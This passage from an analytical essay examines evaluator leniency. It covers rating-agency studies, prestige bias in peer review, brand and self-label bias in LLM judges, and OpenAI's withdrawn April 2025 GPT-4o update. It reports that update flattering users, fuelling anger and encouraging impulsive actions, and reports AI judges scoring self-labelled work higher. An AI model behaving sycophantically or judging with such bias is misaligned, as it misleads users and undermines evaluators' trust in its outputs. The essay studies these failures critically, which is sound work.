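The effect was stronger for complex deals. The estimates imply practically no favour for a deal with a single tranche, and more with each added tranche. This fits the idea that agencies show more favour where outsiders find it harder to check their work. The effect was also nearly three times as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as in the years before the boom and after the crisis, as Bolton and colleagues would predict. The effect appeared at all three agencies.

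Simple averages show the same pattern. Tranches below AAA made up 33% of the average deal that Moody's rated, but only 25% for the top 5% of its clients, so AAA investors in those clients' deals had less protection against losses. Yet where loan data were available, the loans in those deals performed worse, with 1.55% seriously behind on payments, compared with 1.24% overall.

The main weakness of this study is that generous ratings could attract business rather than result from it. Suppose Fitch's analysts honestly think better of a certain kind of Spanish mortgage than S&P's do. A bank that sells such mortgages will send more of its work to Fitch, and the data will show that the bank gets its best ratings from the agency it does most business with. Investors end up with an overgenerous rating either way, but in this example the bank has chosen the more lenient agency, and its business hasn't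 changed the analysts' judgement.

He and colleagues looked for signs of inflated ratings in the prices investors paid. Two AAA tranches should carry about the same risk whoever issued them, so investors should accept about the same interest on both. But at the height of the boom in 2006, AAA debt from an issuer with a tenth of the market had to offer a yield spread (the extra interest above a benchmark rate) about 13% larger than similar debt from a very small issuer. When the researchers compared each issuer with itself over time, the gap was still about 10%. They found no significant difference outside the boom years. During the boom, investors seem to have suspected that AAA ratings were less reliable when the issuer was large.

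Later prices suggest they were right. By April 2009, AAA tranches that large issuers had sold during the boom had lost about 10 percentage points more of their value than similar tranches from small issuers. For lower-rated tranches, the gap was about 11 points. The six largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis.

Two of these results are fragile. Large issuers also got a larger share of each deal rated AAA, but this result and the extra fall in AAA prices both disappeared when the researchers compared each issuer only with itself over time. For the AAA shares, the researchers reply that this test discards most of the useful information because the same banks were large year after year. That is reasonable, but it means something else about those banks could explain both results.

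The high ratings could also have been honest errors. If large banks filled their pools with worse mortgages in ways that the agencies' models missed, the ratings would be too high even if the agencies were not being lenient. The investors would then have noticed something that the agencies had overlooked.

### A new owner and old clients

Moody's became a separate listed company in October 2000, while S&P remained part of the publisher McGraw Hill. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou used this difference in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* to study how greater pressure to increase revenue affects an agency's ratings. They looked at new corporate bonds that both agencies had rated. From 1995 to 1999, across 5,722 bonds, Moody's was on average 0.302 notches tougher than S&P. From 2001 to 2005, across 2,783 bonds, it was on average 0.286 notches more generous.

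The total shift was 0.588 notches, worth about $260,000 a year in interest to the issuer of an average bond. S&P's standards showed no change, so the shift came from Moody's. It was larger for large issuers of structured debt, for companies that issued a lot of corporate bonds, and in industries where Fitch competed hardest. Moody's ratings also became less accurate at predicting default, relative to S&P's, so Moody's had not simply corrected ratings that were too strict.

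A former managing director recalled that Moody's had once resembled "a university academic department" but came to put revenue first. However, the study follows one company through one change, so anything else that happened to Moody's around 2000 could explain the shift. The researchers checked the most obvious alternative explanations. The shift also appeared in industries where competition from Fitch had barely changed, and the chief executive after the flotation had been in senior management since 1996.

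Long relationships seem to help clients as well. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 US companies that S&P rated between 1986 and 2005. A company that had been a client for 11 years was rated 0.61 notches higher than an otherwise similar company in its first year. Companies with longer relationships did not default less often, and investors demanded more interest on their bonds than on equally rated bonds from newer clients.

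Mählmann offers two explanations and says that his data can't distinguish between them. S&P may have gone easy on clients that brought it steady work. Or S&P may have been doing its best, while the companies learned over the years which private information to share and how to argue against a grade they disliked. S&P was also quicker to downgrade its long-standing clients' bonds after they had been sold. This suggests that the first ratings were too high, but also that S&P didn't protect these clients for long.

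Another reason to doubt that fees explain Mählmann's result is that large US companies normally need ratings from both Moody's and S&P to reach many investors. A company angry with one agency can't easily leave, so the fees at risk are close to zero. Mählmann points out that both agencies should then prefer to be strict, because that protects their position. Structured debt was different because a bank could use any two of the three agencies, or only one.

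### The same loan when a downgrade costs more

Studies that compare clients always leave some doubt about whether the clients differ in other ways. Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* avoids much of this problem by studying bank loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The loan contract lists which interest rates apply to which ratings, and the interest rate goes up when the rating falls far enough.

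In 2005, Walt Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would not change its interest rate, but a downgrade from A to A- would raise the rate by one basis point, which could cost Disney about $225,000 a year. Both downgrades are one notch and should depend only on Disney's finances. However, an agency that wants to please its client has a reason to hesitate only over the second.

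The sample covers 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. That chance was 0.67 percentage points, or 26%, lower when a downgrade would raise the interest rate by about 12 basis points more (one standard deviation). The downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later. These estimates compare each borrower with itself and control for its current rating, size, debts and profits, the terms of the loan, and conditions in each quarter.

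The researchers then compared each loan only with itself, as the cost of the next downgrade changed during the life of the loan. The effect roughly doubled, to 1.43 percentage points. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation for this result, since the borrower had already agreed to the terms. The comparison also controls for fixed differences between companies that signed different kinds of contract.

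Other checks tie the effect to the agency's influence over the client's costs. When two agencies rate a borrower, the better rating generally sets the interest rate. Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating was the one that set it. For similar loans whose interest depended on accounting figures instead of ratings, the steepness of the table was not linked to downgrades in this way.

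A borrower facing an expensive downgrade also has more reason to hide bad news from the agency, which can't react to what it doesn't know. To test this, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices fell by half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015. Everybody could see that these companies were in trouble, but the agencies mostly downgraded those for which a downgrade was cheap. With only 16 such downgrades, this test is less solid than the main result, but it suggests that hidden information isn't the explanation.

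The agencies may have acted partly out of mercy. A downgrade makes borrowing more expensive, which can push a weak company closer to default, and an analyst might hold back for that reason without thinking of fees, although the agencies' own rules forbid this. But the effect was no stronger for borrowers one notch above junk, where a downgrade does the most harm. The agencies also seemed readier to upgrade borrowers who would save money from it, which mercy towards struggling companies would not explain, though the evidence on upgrades is weaker.

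The study comes closest to the question of commercial success when it compares clients by their value to the agency. Herpfer and Maturana measured this by how much the client had borrowed in the past four years and by whether it had a junk rating. Junk-rated companies made up 19% of Moody's corporate ratings in 2020 but 36% of the revenue from them. On both measures, agencies were more reluctant to impose a costly downgrade on more profitable clients. When the researchers compared each loan only with itself, the result for junk-rated clients remained statistically significant. The result for heavy borrowers was about the same size but no longer significant.

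Few people would call a company with a junk rating commercially successful. Like most of the ratings evidence, this result is about how valuable a client is to the agency, not how much the client sells.

Fines don't seem to have changed the rating agencies' behavior much. S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle US government claims over its ratings of structured debt before the financial crisis, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. Both promised to do better. Herpfer and Maturana found that downgrades were rarer when they were costly. This pattern had been fairly stable since 2001, and they found no sign that it weakened after S&P's settlement. But their data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled, and cover only seven quarters after S&P's settlement. Only one borrower in forty is downgraded per quarter, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

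The lenders seem to know that the ratings are lenient. On loans where a downgrade would be one standard deviation more expensive, banks charged extra interest equal to about 6% of the average spread. Investors who later bought such loans from the banks appear to have asked for less compensation, although this finding is based on prices for only 75 loans. If this holds more widely, lenient ratings most hurt the people who know least about how the agencies work.

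### Large clients, safe clients and wanted clients

Large borrowers may deserve better ratings, since they tend to have more varied income and governments often rescue large banks. Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), in *Bank ratings*, ranked banks by their credit ratings and then by their risk of default two years later, estimated with a model that uses share prices. For every 100 banks ranked, a bank that was two standard deviations larger stood 15 places higher by credit rating than its default risk justified, roughly the difference between A- and A.

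That result alone is weak evidence of leniency. A government rescue can save a bank's lenders while its shareholders lose nearly everything, so a large bank's debt may well be safer than its share price suggests. But Hau and colleagues also found that a bank got especially good ratings from an agency when it gave that agency a lot of structured debt to rate. State backing can't explain why one agency was more generous than another, because a government guarantee is worth the same whichever agency assesses it. Ratings shopping is also a less likely explanation here than in structured debt, because the generous ratings were of the bank itself, while the agency's business came from rating structured debt.

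Safety also can't explain the interest rates that He and colleagues found. Investors demanded more interest on large issuers' debt, but they would have accepted less if they had thought it was safer than its rating implied.

An agency's need for clients can matter as much as a client's size. In July 2011 S&P discovered inconsistencies in how it rated one type of security backed by commercial property loans. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. Issuers and investors were so annoyed that S&P got no work in that part of the market for more than a year. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches. S&P's ratings had been no higher than its rivals' before the incident but were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher after it.

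S&P's ratings of other securities backed by commercial property, where it had kept its clients, showed no such change. This suggests that S&P became more generous to win back business. Issuers may also have hired S&P mainly for deals it viewed favorably, which would exaggerate the effect. The rise was greatest for large deals and for issuers who sold many of them, so client size mattered here too. But S&P was most generous when it had few clients in this market to lose. In terms of the inequality, it had a lot of future fees to gain and, after an embarrassing mistake, less reputation to protect.

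The agencies' second defence is that they made honest mistakes about unusually complicated products. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the historical data and assumptions it had used "significantly underestimated the severity of what has actually occurred". This defence has some merit. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model assumed constantly rising house prices and would break down if prices fell by 2%. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, which would have inflated the ratings of large and small clients alike.

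But a mistake of that kind doesn't explain why ratings improved with the amount of business a client brought. It also doesn't explain Herpfer and Maturana's results for bank loans, which are fairly simple products. And S&P and Moody's admitted in their settlements that they had failed to follow their own standards when rating structured debt.

Together, the studies make a good case that rating agencies have been more lenient when a harsh rating would cost an important client money, though no single study proves it. Herpfer and Maturana's study has the best design, but its evidence is clearer on whether the downgrade's cost to the client matters than on whether the client's value to the agency does. Efing and Hau measure that value more directly but can't fully exclude ratings shopping. However, each study has a different main weakness, so it would take several unrelated coincidences to produce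 the whole pattern if agencies were doing no favours.

### From bonds to AI models

The inequality can hold for AI evaluators even if they receive no cash, because early access and free use can take the place of fees. Like agencies that rate structured debt, AI evaluators have few clients, and the same ones come back. An evaluator could therefore lose much of its future work over a single dispute with a leading developer. Illinois' audit law, under which developers hire their own auditors, comes closest to the issuer-pays model.

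AI evaluators may be in a weaker position than the agencies were with ordinary corporate bonds. A large company needs both Moody's and S&P and can't easily drop either. No similar custom requires an AI developer to keep using a particular evaluator. AI models are also hard for outsiders to check, and Efing and Hau found the largest favours in the deals that were hardest to check.

Herpfer and Maturana's result suggests also looking for leniency near the thresholds in developers' safety commitments. Some developers promise stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, so a finding just above the threshold could delay a release, while one just below it would not. If AI evaluators behave like rating agencies, they will be most reluctant to report a result that crosses the threshold, especially when the delay would be expensive. Nobody seems to have tested this,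 but researchers could check whether results cluster just below such thresholds.

New evaluators deserve as much scrutiny as established ones. S&P gave generous ratings when it was trying to re-enter a market, and a new evaluator seeking its first contract with a major AI developer is in a similar position, with less reputation to lose.

However, Moody's and S&P are businesses that earn large profits from the companies they rate, while several of the best-known AI evaluators are nonprofits that refuse developers' money. We can learn little from the ratings evidence about how these nonprofits behave. Kedia and colleagues' findings suggest that ownership matters, so a shareholder-owned AI evaluator might act more like a rating agency than a nonprofit would. There is also no reason to expect effects of the same size in AI evaluation, such as harsh findings being 26% rarer when they are expensive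 for the developer.

The greatest difference is that AI has no equivalent of default. A borrower either pays on time or doesn't, so the agencies' mistakes become visible over thousands of bonds. Suppose an evaluator calls 20 AI models safe when each has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. There is a 36% chance that none of them will, and the evaluator's record will then look perfect. Even if an incident does happen, people may disagree about whether the model caused it or whether the evaluator could have foreseen it. An AI evaluator that goes easy on a client is therefore less likely to be found out than a rating agency, so it has less reason to avoid doing so. Researchers also can't yet repeat most of these studies on AI, because they have no later event to check the verdicts against.

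## When a famous name or satisfied users count as evidence of quality

Rating agencies had a financial reason to be lenient, but an evaluator who earns nothing from a company may still judge its product leniently just because the product is well known and people like it.

It is reasonable to treat a good track record as evidence of quality. If two chatbots give the same odd answer in a test, and one of them has been answering the public for years with few complaints, the odd answer is more likely to be a fluke in that one. Ahujaa (2022), a science commentator writing in the Financial Times, describes a similar argument that favouring prizewinning scientists might be a reasonable short-cut, because prizes are one benchmark of quality. The practice worries her more than it reassures her, but the argument is sound within limits. Problems start when several people rely on a track record one after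 another.

### Counting the same record twice

Suppose that half of all chatbots of a certain kind have a serious flaw, so the odds that any given one is sound start at 1 to 1. One such chatbot is popular and has drawn few complaints, a record three times as common among sound chatbots as among flawed ones. An evaluator then tests it and gets a worrying result, which is twice as common among flawed chatbots as among sound ones.

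Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by the strength of each independent piece of evidence:

1/1 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/2.

Odds of 3 to 2 mean a 60% chance that the chatbot is sound and a 40% chance that it has a serious flaw.

Suppose a hospital that also knows about the track record reads the evaluator's report before deciding whether to buy the chatbot. If the evaluator reports only the test, the hospital multiplies by 3 for the record and gets the correct 40%. But the evaluator may already have allowed for the record and written that the evidence favours the chatbot by 3 to 2. If the hospital mistakes this for the test result, it will multiply by 3 again and get odds of 9 to 2. An insurer who relies on the hospital's conclusion could count the record a third time.

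| Who allows for the track record | Odds that the chatbot is sound | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| Either the evaluator or the hospital | 3 to 2 | 40% |
| The evaluator and the hospital | 9 to 2 | 18% |
| The evaluator, the hospital and the insurer | 27 to 2 | 7% |

Everyone in this example used true information and acted honestly. The mistake happened because the report did not separate what the test showed from what the evaluator already believed. By the definition used so far, the evaluator was lenient even though 40% is the right number, because the same test result would have led to a harsher report on an obscure chatbot.

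An obscure chatbot with no track record and the same test result has a 67% chance of a serious flaw, so some extra trust in the popular one is justified. The popular chatbot's actual risk is 40%, and a hospital that treats it as 18% trusts it too much. An outside observer can't distinguish that hospital from one that uses the correct figure, because both appear simply to trust a popular product.

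The factor of 3 also depends on the flaw. Customers quickly notice a chatbot that crashes or gets simple facts wrong, so a popular chatbot probably does neither very often. Few customers ask for help with a crime, so their satisfaction is almost no evidence of how the chatbot would respond, and the factor should be close to 1. If customers enjoy the flaw, the factor falls below 1 and popularity becomes evidence that the chatbot has it. People may also have bought the product because earlier evaluators praised it. If so, even an evaluator who uses the sales record only once is partly counting those earlier evaluations again.

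### One paper under three names

Researchers can test whether fame softens judgements by sending the same academic paper to many reviewers and changing only the name on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The paper had never appeared online, so they could not look up who wrote it.

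An author's name in the invitation could affect who agrees to review, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from people whose invitation didn't name an author. These reviewers learned the author's name, if at all, when they opened the paper.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
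| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

One reviewer in five would have accepted the paper without changes when it carried Smith's name, compared with one in fifty when it carried Inoua's. These recommendations matter a lot, because 93% of the papers this journal sent back for revision after the first round were eventually published.

The rejection rate among reviewers who saw no name provides a baseline, which arguments about whether a famous scientist gets too many citations lack. Compared with that baseline, the name of Smith, the famous author, lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and the name of Inoua, the unknown author, raised it by 17.

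Huber and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is the halo effect, in which a good general impression of somebody raises the scores for particular qualities that the rater has not checked. The reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and those who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings on all six, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A reviewer might reasonably trust Smith more on things that a reader can't see, such as whether he handled the data with care. It's harder to justify rating the tables higher because of his name, since reviewers can judge those for themselves.

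Self-interest is an unlikely explanation. The reports were anonymous, so reviewers could not win Smith's favour by writing a kind one, and few are likely to have known him personally. The experiment is useful here because the credit-rating studies could never fully separate an analyst's honest opinion from the agency's interest in a client.

However, the study used only one paper, in one field, with one very famous author. Reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about. Nobody knows what verdict the paper deserved, so the reviewers who saw Smith's name may have judged it more accurately than those who saw no name.

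Smith's fame also made people more willing to review the paper. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied agreed, compared with about 31% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew from the invitation that the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who learned his name after agreeing. After adjusting for this difference, anonymity would not have helped Inoua by a statistically significant amount, but Smith's advantage remained large.

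Other experiments have found much less bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on the subject are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

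Part of the disagreement may come from how strong the signal is. A Nobel prize is much rarer than a post at a good university, and raters have less to be generous about in a short abstract than in a full paper. The 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua is therefore probably close to the largest effect a name can have. *The present and future of peer review* describes the result closest to AI companies, from a computing conference. Reviewers there who could see names and affiliations were significantly more likely than those who couldn't to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

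### Whether a good impression dulls the search

A reviewer who admires an author might find the same faults as other reviewers but forgive them, or might look less carefully. Huber and colleagues could not tell which, because the paper they gave reviewers had no known errors. The surgeon Kanu Okike and his colleagues wrote a fake study about communication during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it and submitted it to an orthopaedic journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Sixty-two reviewers saw the names of well-known authors from prestigious institutions, and 57 saw no names.

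Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers who saw the famous names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. The reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher out of ten. The researchers had expected the names to make reviewers miss more errors, according to the trial's registration on MedPath, but both groups found the same number.

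Okike's results call for caution because both groups found, on average, fewer than one of the five errors, which left little room to detect a difference. The study also had no group that saw unknown authors, so reviewers may be kinder whenever they see any names. Huber and colleagues' results make that less likely, since an unknown name made their reviewers harsher.

Another trial suggests that a good impression can make reviewers search less thoroughly for errors after all. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two journals judge a fabricated study. The study's two versions differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias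 in peer review of journal submissions*. They also rated the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical.

In one way, a positive result is closer to commercial success than a famous name is, because in both cases the reviewer sees something that appears to work. A journal editor interviewed for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals* saw similar leniency towards famous authors. Reviewers who recognised famous research groups would write "really short superficial reviews" full of undeserved praise, and the editor said that this stopped once the journal hid the names. That's one person's recollection, but it describes reviewers who weren't examining the work closely.

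For AI models, searching less thoroughly for flaws would be worse than playing down the flaws found. A colleague who reads the notes can disagree with how an evaluator judged a recorded flaw, but the notes won't show any flaws the evaluator missed by stopping after two days because everything seemed fine. The evaluator may not realise that they went easy on the product.

### Brand names and AI judges

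Researchers often use language models to judge the output of other language models, which makes it easy to test the effect of a name thousands of times. Saraf and colleagues had three models judge one another's blog posts, and the effect was clearest when Gemini judged its own. It chose its own posts 45% of the time when they carried no name, 11% when the same posts carried Gemini's name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. A preference for its own writing would not explain the drop under Gemini's name, so the brand names seem to have mattered.

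*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues that real brand names mix the effect of a judge believing the text is its own with the effect of the brand's reputation. The study therefore left out brand names, and its main experiments used selections of story ingredients, such as events and characters, instead of written text. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from a shared list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made them.

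Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored its own 1.09 points higher than those of the other models, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and set aside two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The apparent favouritism mostly reflected real differences in quality. Evaluators who praise a bestselling product could likewise be responding to its quality.

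The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made them. When the researchers repeated this with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the score for feasibility, whereas Smith's name had raised every rating.

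Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer models and found smaller and messier effects. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10, including an exam answer and a piece about junior chess in Wales. He changed only the filename, which was either neutral or indicated that the document came from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model rated each text 152 times under each filename, for a total of 10,944 calls.

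| Judge | AI name compared with a neutral or human name | Own brand compared with rival brands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The human name in the first column of results is Sergey. Most of the average shifts are 0.2 points or less, and the judges did not share a favourite brand. Only Gemini preferred its own name, and only slightly.

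Larger shifts on individual texts partly cancel out in the averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The judges also used a narrow range of scores, from 2.5 to 6.8, so a small shift can change a ranking. Changing the filename changed Claude's score for the same text by as much as 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between the texts it rated highest and lowest on average.

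In a second study, Popov collected 25,920 ratings of 90 AI-written texts. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under AI names. When the texts had neutral filenames, GPT and Gemini favoured texts from their own model families by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Claude marked its own family's texts down by 0.28.

These studies disagree in several places. Saraf and colleagues found that all three judges liked Claude's name and disliked Gemini's, with ratings moving by up to 12 points out of 100. Popov's average shifts, converted to that scale, were about 1 or 2 points. His models were more than a year newer, which may be one reason for the difference. Saraf and colleagues also asked judges to vote for the best of three posts, and a slight preference can decide a close vote. That would explain the huge swings in votes, but not the larger shifts in ratings.

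The studies' results also differ on self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels* found none in its blind test, while two of Popov's judges favoured their own family's writing without being told whose it was. Popov's judges may have recognised or simply preferred a prose style, which the first study's lists of story ingredients lacked. When the label claimed that the work was the judge's own, all ten judges in the first study scored it higher than work labelled as another model's, but two of Popov's three did not on his own texts. Popov's label was a filename, and a filename that mentions Claude may be a weaker hint to Claude than the first study's words "your own selection". In a small check with one text, Popov also found that the label effect changed when he uploaded the file instead of pasting its contents, so an effect measured in one set-up may not carry over to another.

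In all of these experiments, judges gave opinions about writing or ideas, and none had to search for a safety flaw. If a tester gets working instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, the brand can't change what the tester saw. The brand might still affect how serious the tester thinks the flaw is, or how long they keep trying after the first ten attempts fail, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

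### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means that a model tries to please the user at the expense of accuracy or helpfulness.

OpenAI checked each update in several ways before release. It ran automatic tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety evaluations that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

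OpenAI's April update did well in automatic tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their concern. The company launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and it later described the decision as "the wrong call".

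The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and validate the user. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

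OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. That could be consistent with the New York Times' account if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection. But in the Times' account, the people in charge overruled specialists who had already identified the problem by name, whereas in OpenAI's they overruled a vague feeling.

The testers didn't go easy on the update in either version. Approval from users had its effect afterwards, when somebody had to weigh the testers' unease against the good numbers. The case is therefore more about that decision than about the testers' verdict. It also concerns approval in a trial rather than revenue, since the update had not yet earned anything, although a company that sells subscriptions cares whether people come back every day.

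### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it. That's often what a developer needs to know, because the user is the best judge of whether an explanation was clear. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and they don't yet know what will happen if they follow it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

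The problem is worse with sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with, so the flaw itself raises approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that their answers look preferable without being better.

This should change how we read an A/B test, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one update in ten is too flattering. Flattering updates win 70% of their A/B tests, and the others win half. Testers feel uneasy about 40% of the flattering updates and 10% of the others. If an update wins its A/B test, the chance that it is too flattering rises from 10% to about 13%. If the testers are also uneasy, it rises to about 38%, provided the two signals are independent. The win is still good news about other qualities, such as clarity, but it doesn't offset the testers' unease, because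 it makes it slightly more likely that the update is too flattering.

OpenAI had also used user approval both to train the April update and to test it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model towards answers that users approve of. The A/B test then checked, among other things, whether users approved, so a good result was to be expected and the company learned little from it. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

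A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. If a flaw seriously hurts one user in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that it hurts nobody in a trial of 10,000 people. It would hurt about 5,000 of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery right after the release. One of them jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. This is an example of the exposure effect, because the product's huge audience found in a weekend a flaw that the company's tests had missed. Users in the trial had approved of the flattery, though they were probably not the same users who complained after the launch.

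Frequent use is a poor measure of how much good a product does. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, which is often true. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or troubled may turn to a chatbot more.

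### New launch rules and an old favourite

After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Previously, the safety evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also promised to act on qualitative signals such as testers' impressions and to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and it planned an optional early phase in which interested users could try a model and give direct feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI's lack of one was not due to any great technical difficulty.

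By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's board also has a safety committee that can halt releases. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. So people outside the product team can delay a launch, though this doesn't show that they would do so over a flaw that users like.

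The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version, from March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but it left hundreds of millions of people with a chatbot that the company itself considered too flattering.

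In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. When Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. These customers, at least, wanted the model that the specialists found worse at detecting mental health problems.

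In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to the New York Times. A memo linked to his message included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is evidence of commercial pressure on the company, but it doesn't show what its evaluators concluded about any model.

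The users who wanted GPT-4o back also had ordinary reasons. OpenAI (2026) says some needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. A warm tone is not a flaw in itself, and a developer can try to keep it while removing the flattery.

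OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, so withdrawing it had become much easier. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, but it assumed 100 million daily users, which may be too low for a product that already had 800 million weekly users in 2025.

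## When a product is too widely used to reject: Microsoft's government cloud

OpenAI retired GPT-4o when few people still used it. A product that many organisations depend on is much harder to withdraw, and it may be approved even after evaluators find serious problems with it. The best-documented example is a US government review of Microsoft's cloud software. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the case in 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

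### A review that agencies did not have to wait for

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, checks the security of cloud services, which run in a company's data centres instead of on the government's own machines. The Obama administration created it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same product. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

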